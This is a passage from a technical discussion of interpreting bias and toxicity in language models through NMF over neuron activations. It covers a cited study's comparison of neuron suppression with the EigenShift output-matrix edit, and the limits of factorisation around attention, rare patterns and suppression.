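| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |

SiLU turns a gate input of −1 into about −0.27, so the gate is nearly closed but slightly negative, and an up-projection of −2 then gives a positive activation of about 0.54. A gate input of 0.44 with an up-projection of 2 gives about the same activation. NMF is applied only to the product, so it can't distinguish the two cases. For a component whose activations are mostly small, the analyst should also record the gate values.

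*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines an ungated neuron whose input is strongly positive on verbs of speech, such as "whispered", and strongly negative on "is" and "are". After GELU, the neuron adds almost nothing to the output on "is", whereas a gated neuron with similar activations would affect the output both when they are strongly positive and when they are strongly negative.

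Split NMF, like Cammarata's audits, treats the positive and negative poles of a neuron separately. If most poles have one main function, that is an argument for split NMF independent of how well it fits the data. Semi-NMF ties the two poles together, so a component that uses one pole will also predict opposite activity whenever its weight has the wrong sign for the other.

### Recognising a behaviour and producing it

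Text about a stereotype may activate neurons that help the model recognise the stereotype, even when the model goes on to reject it. For toxic language, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues argue in *Redefining Experts* (NeurIPS 2025) that earlier methods looked for neurons that detect toxicity and then suppressed them as if they produced it.

They first tested how well neurons detect toxic comments in English and Chinese. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a neuron is more active on a random toxic comment than on a random harmless one, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. On the English comments, the neuron method averaged 54.66 per cent and classifiers that used whole layers averaged 63.32 per cent. Only 3.7 to 9.5 per cent of neurons scored above 55 per cent.

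Shaik and colleagues conclude that individual neurons are unreliable detectors. That is probably true of most neurons, but the test understates how informative some of them are. A neuron with a score of 35 is as informative as one with 65, but it fires less on toxic text. Shone and Dunlap got better results from a few chosen neurons. Whole layers did better than individual neurons, which gives some support to looking at groups, though a layer is much larger than an NMF component and 63 per cent is still weak.

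The next test compared ways of reducing toxicity. The table shows the results for Llama 2.

| Change to the model | Toxic output | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.13% | 6.23 |
| "Expert" neurons set to zero | 0% | about 43,500 |
| "Expert" neurons scaled down equally | 0.13% | 741.65 |
| "Expert" neurons scaled down by how well they detect toxicity | 3.59% | 19.30 |
| EigenShift | 4.71% | 9.84 |

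Setting the neurons to zero stopped the model from producing sensible text, which is why it produced no toxic text. Earlier work had counted any neuron that scored above 50 as an expert. By that rule, 11 to 23 per cent of the neurons in the four English-language models are experts, and zeroing close to that share would damage a model regardless of what the neurons did.

EigenShift, their own method, leaves the neurons unchanged. It uses singular value decomposition, a relative of PCA, to split the unembedding matrix into separate directions. For each direction, it compares the model's final vectors just before toxic words with those just before harmless ones, then weakens the directions with the largest difference. This more than halved toxicity in Llama 2 with much less damage, but in GPT-2 XL toxic output fell only from 8.80 to 8.01 per cent.

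The result is good evidence that changing a model close to its output can be safer than suppressing whatever activates on toxic text. It is weaker evidence that detecting toxicity and producing it are separate inside the model, because EigenShift edits only the final matrix. For any given text, the activations in every earlier layer stay the same, and so does any ability to detect toxicity there.

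A similar confusion could explain some of the cases where removing neurons or features increased bias. If a component helps the model recognise a stereotype and avoid it, it will be active on the prompts where bias is a risk, and removing it will increase bias. To check for this, the analyst can add prompts in which a speaker states a stereotype and the model has to agree or disagree. A component that is equally active either way is more likely to be involved in recognising the stereotype.

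### Attention is missing from the matrix

The stacked matrix contains only feed-forward neurons, but attention moves information about the demographic group to the position where the model predicts the next word. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote a particular next token and the attention heads associated with them. Ablating an associated head lowered the probability of that token. NMF would list such a neuron but not the head that drives it. Two neurons could also fire together because the same head feeds both, and their component would look like a group of cooperating neurons.

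A simple test roughly estimates how much of the bias feed-forward neurons could account for. On the Muslim prompt, the analyst replaces every neuron's activation, from the group term onwards, with its activation on the Christian prompt. If the bias difference falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the remaining third reaches the output through the word's embedding and the attention heads, and no component can explain it. It would make sense to run this test before the factorisation.

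### What the factorisation can miss

A component can reconstruct activations well and still have little effect on the output. Suppose one pattern of activity has a size of 10 and raises the log-probability gap by 0.001 per unit, while another has a size of 0.5 and raises it by 0.4 per unit. If they involve different neurons, the first accounts for 99.75 per cent of the squared activity but only about 5 per cent of the total effect (0.01 of 0.21). NMF would favour the first pattern. Multiplying each activation by its gradient before the factorisation could address this by grouping neurons according to their effect on the bias measure. The products can be negative, so this would need semi-NMF or separate rows for positive and negative values, and the components would no longer describe the model's activity in general.

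NMF easily misses rare patterns when k is small. If 50 neurons have an activation of 2 on four of 400 prompts, they add 4 × 50 × 2² = 800 to the sum of squares. Another 50 neurons with an activation of 1 on half of the prompts add 10,000. With few components, NMF will fit the common pattern and leave the rare one in the error. This matters because a model may treat a group badly in only a few situations. Adding more prompts of that kind would help, but the analyst has to know which situations to add. Tigges and colleagues mention a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, which prompts about skiing would not reveal.

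Ordinary NMF also can't represent one neuron suppressing another, because its components can only add. Suppose neuron S in layer 5 suppresses neuron T in layer 9, and T promotes the unkind continuation. On the Christian prompt, S's activation is 2 and T's is 1. On the Muslim prompt, S's activation is 0, so T's rises to 3. The bias appears because S is inactive, and a component can't represent missing activity.

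NMF with two components can fit these four numbers exactly in several ways. One puts S and T in separate components, which hides the suppression. Another has a component with weights of 2 for S and 1 for T, active only on the Christian prompt, so the suppressor and the neuron it suppresses appear to work together. Semi-NMF can represent the suppression, with one component that sets T to 3 on both prompts and another that raises S and lowers T by equal amounts on the Christian prompt. But this fits no better than the other two, and the same numbers could arise if something else in the model raised S and lowered T. To test whether S suppresses T, the analyst has to set S to zero on the Christian prompt and see whether T rises from 1 to 3.
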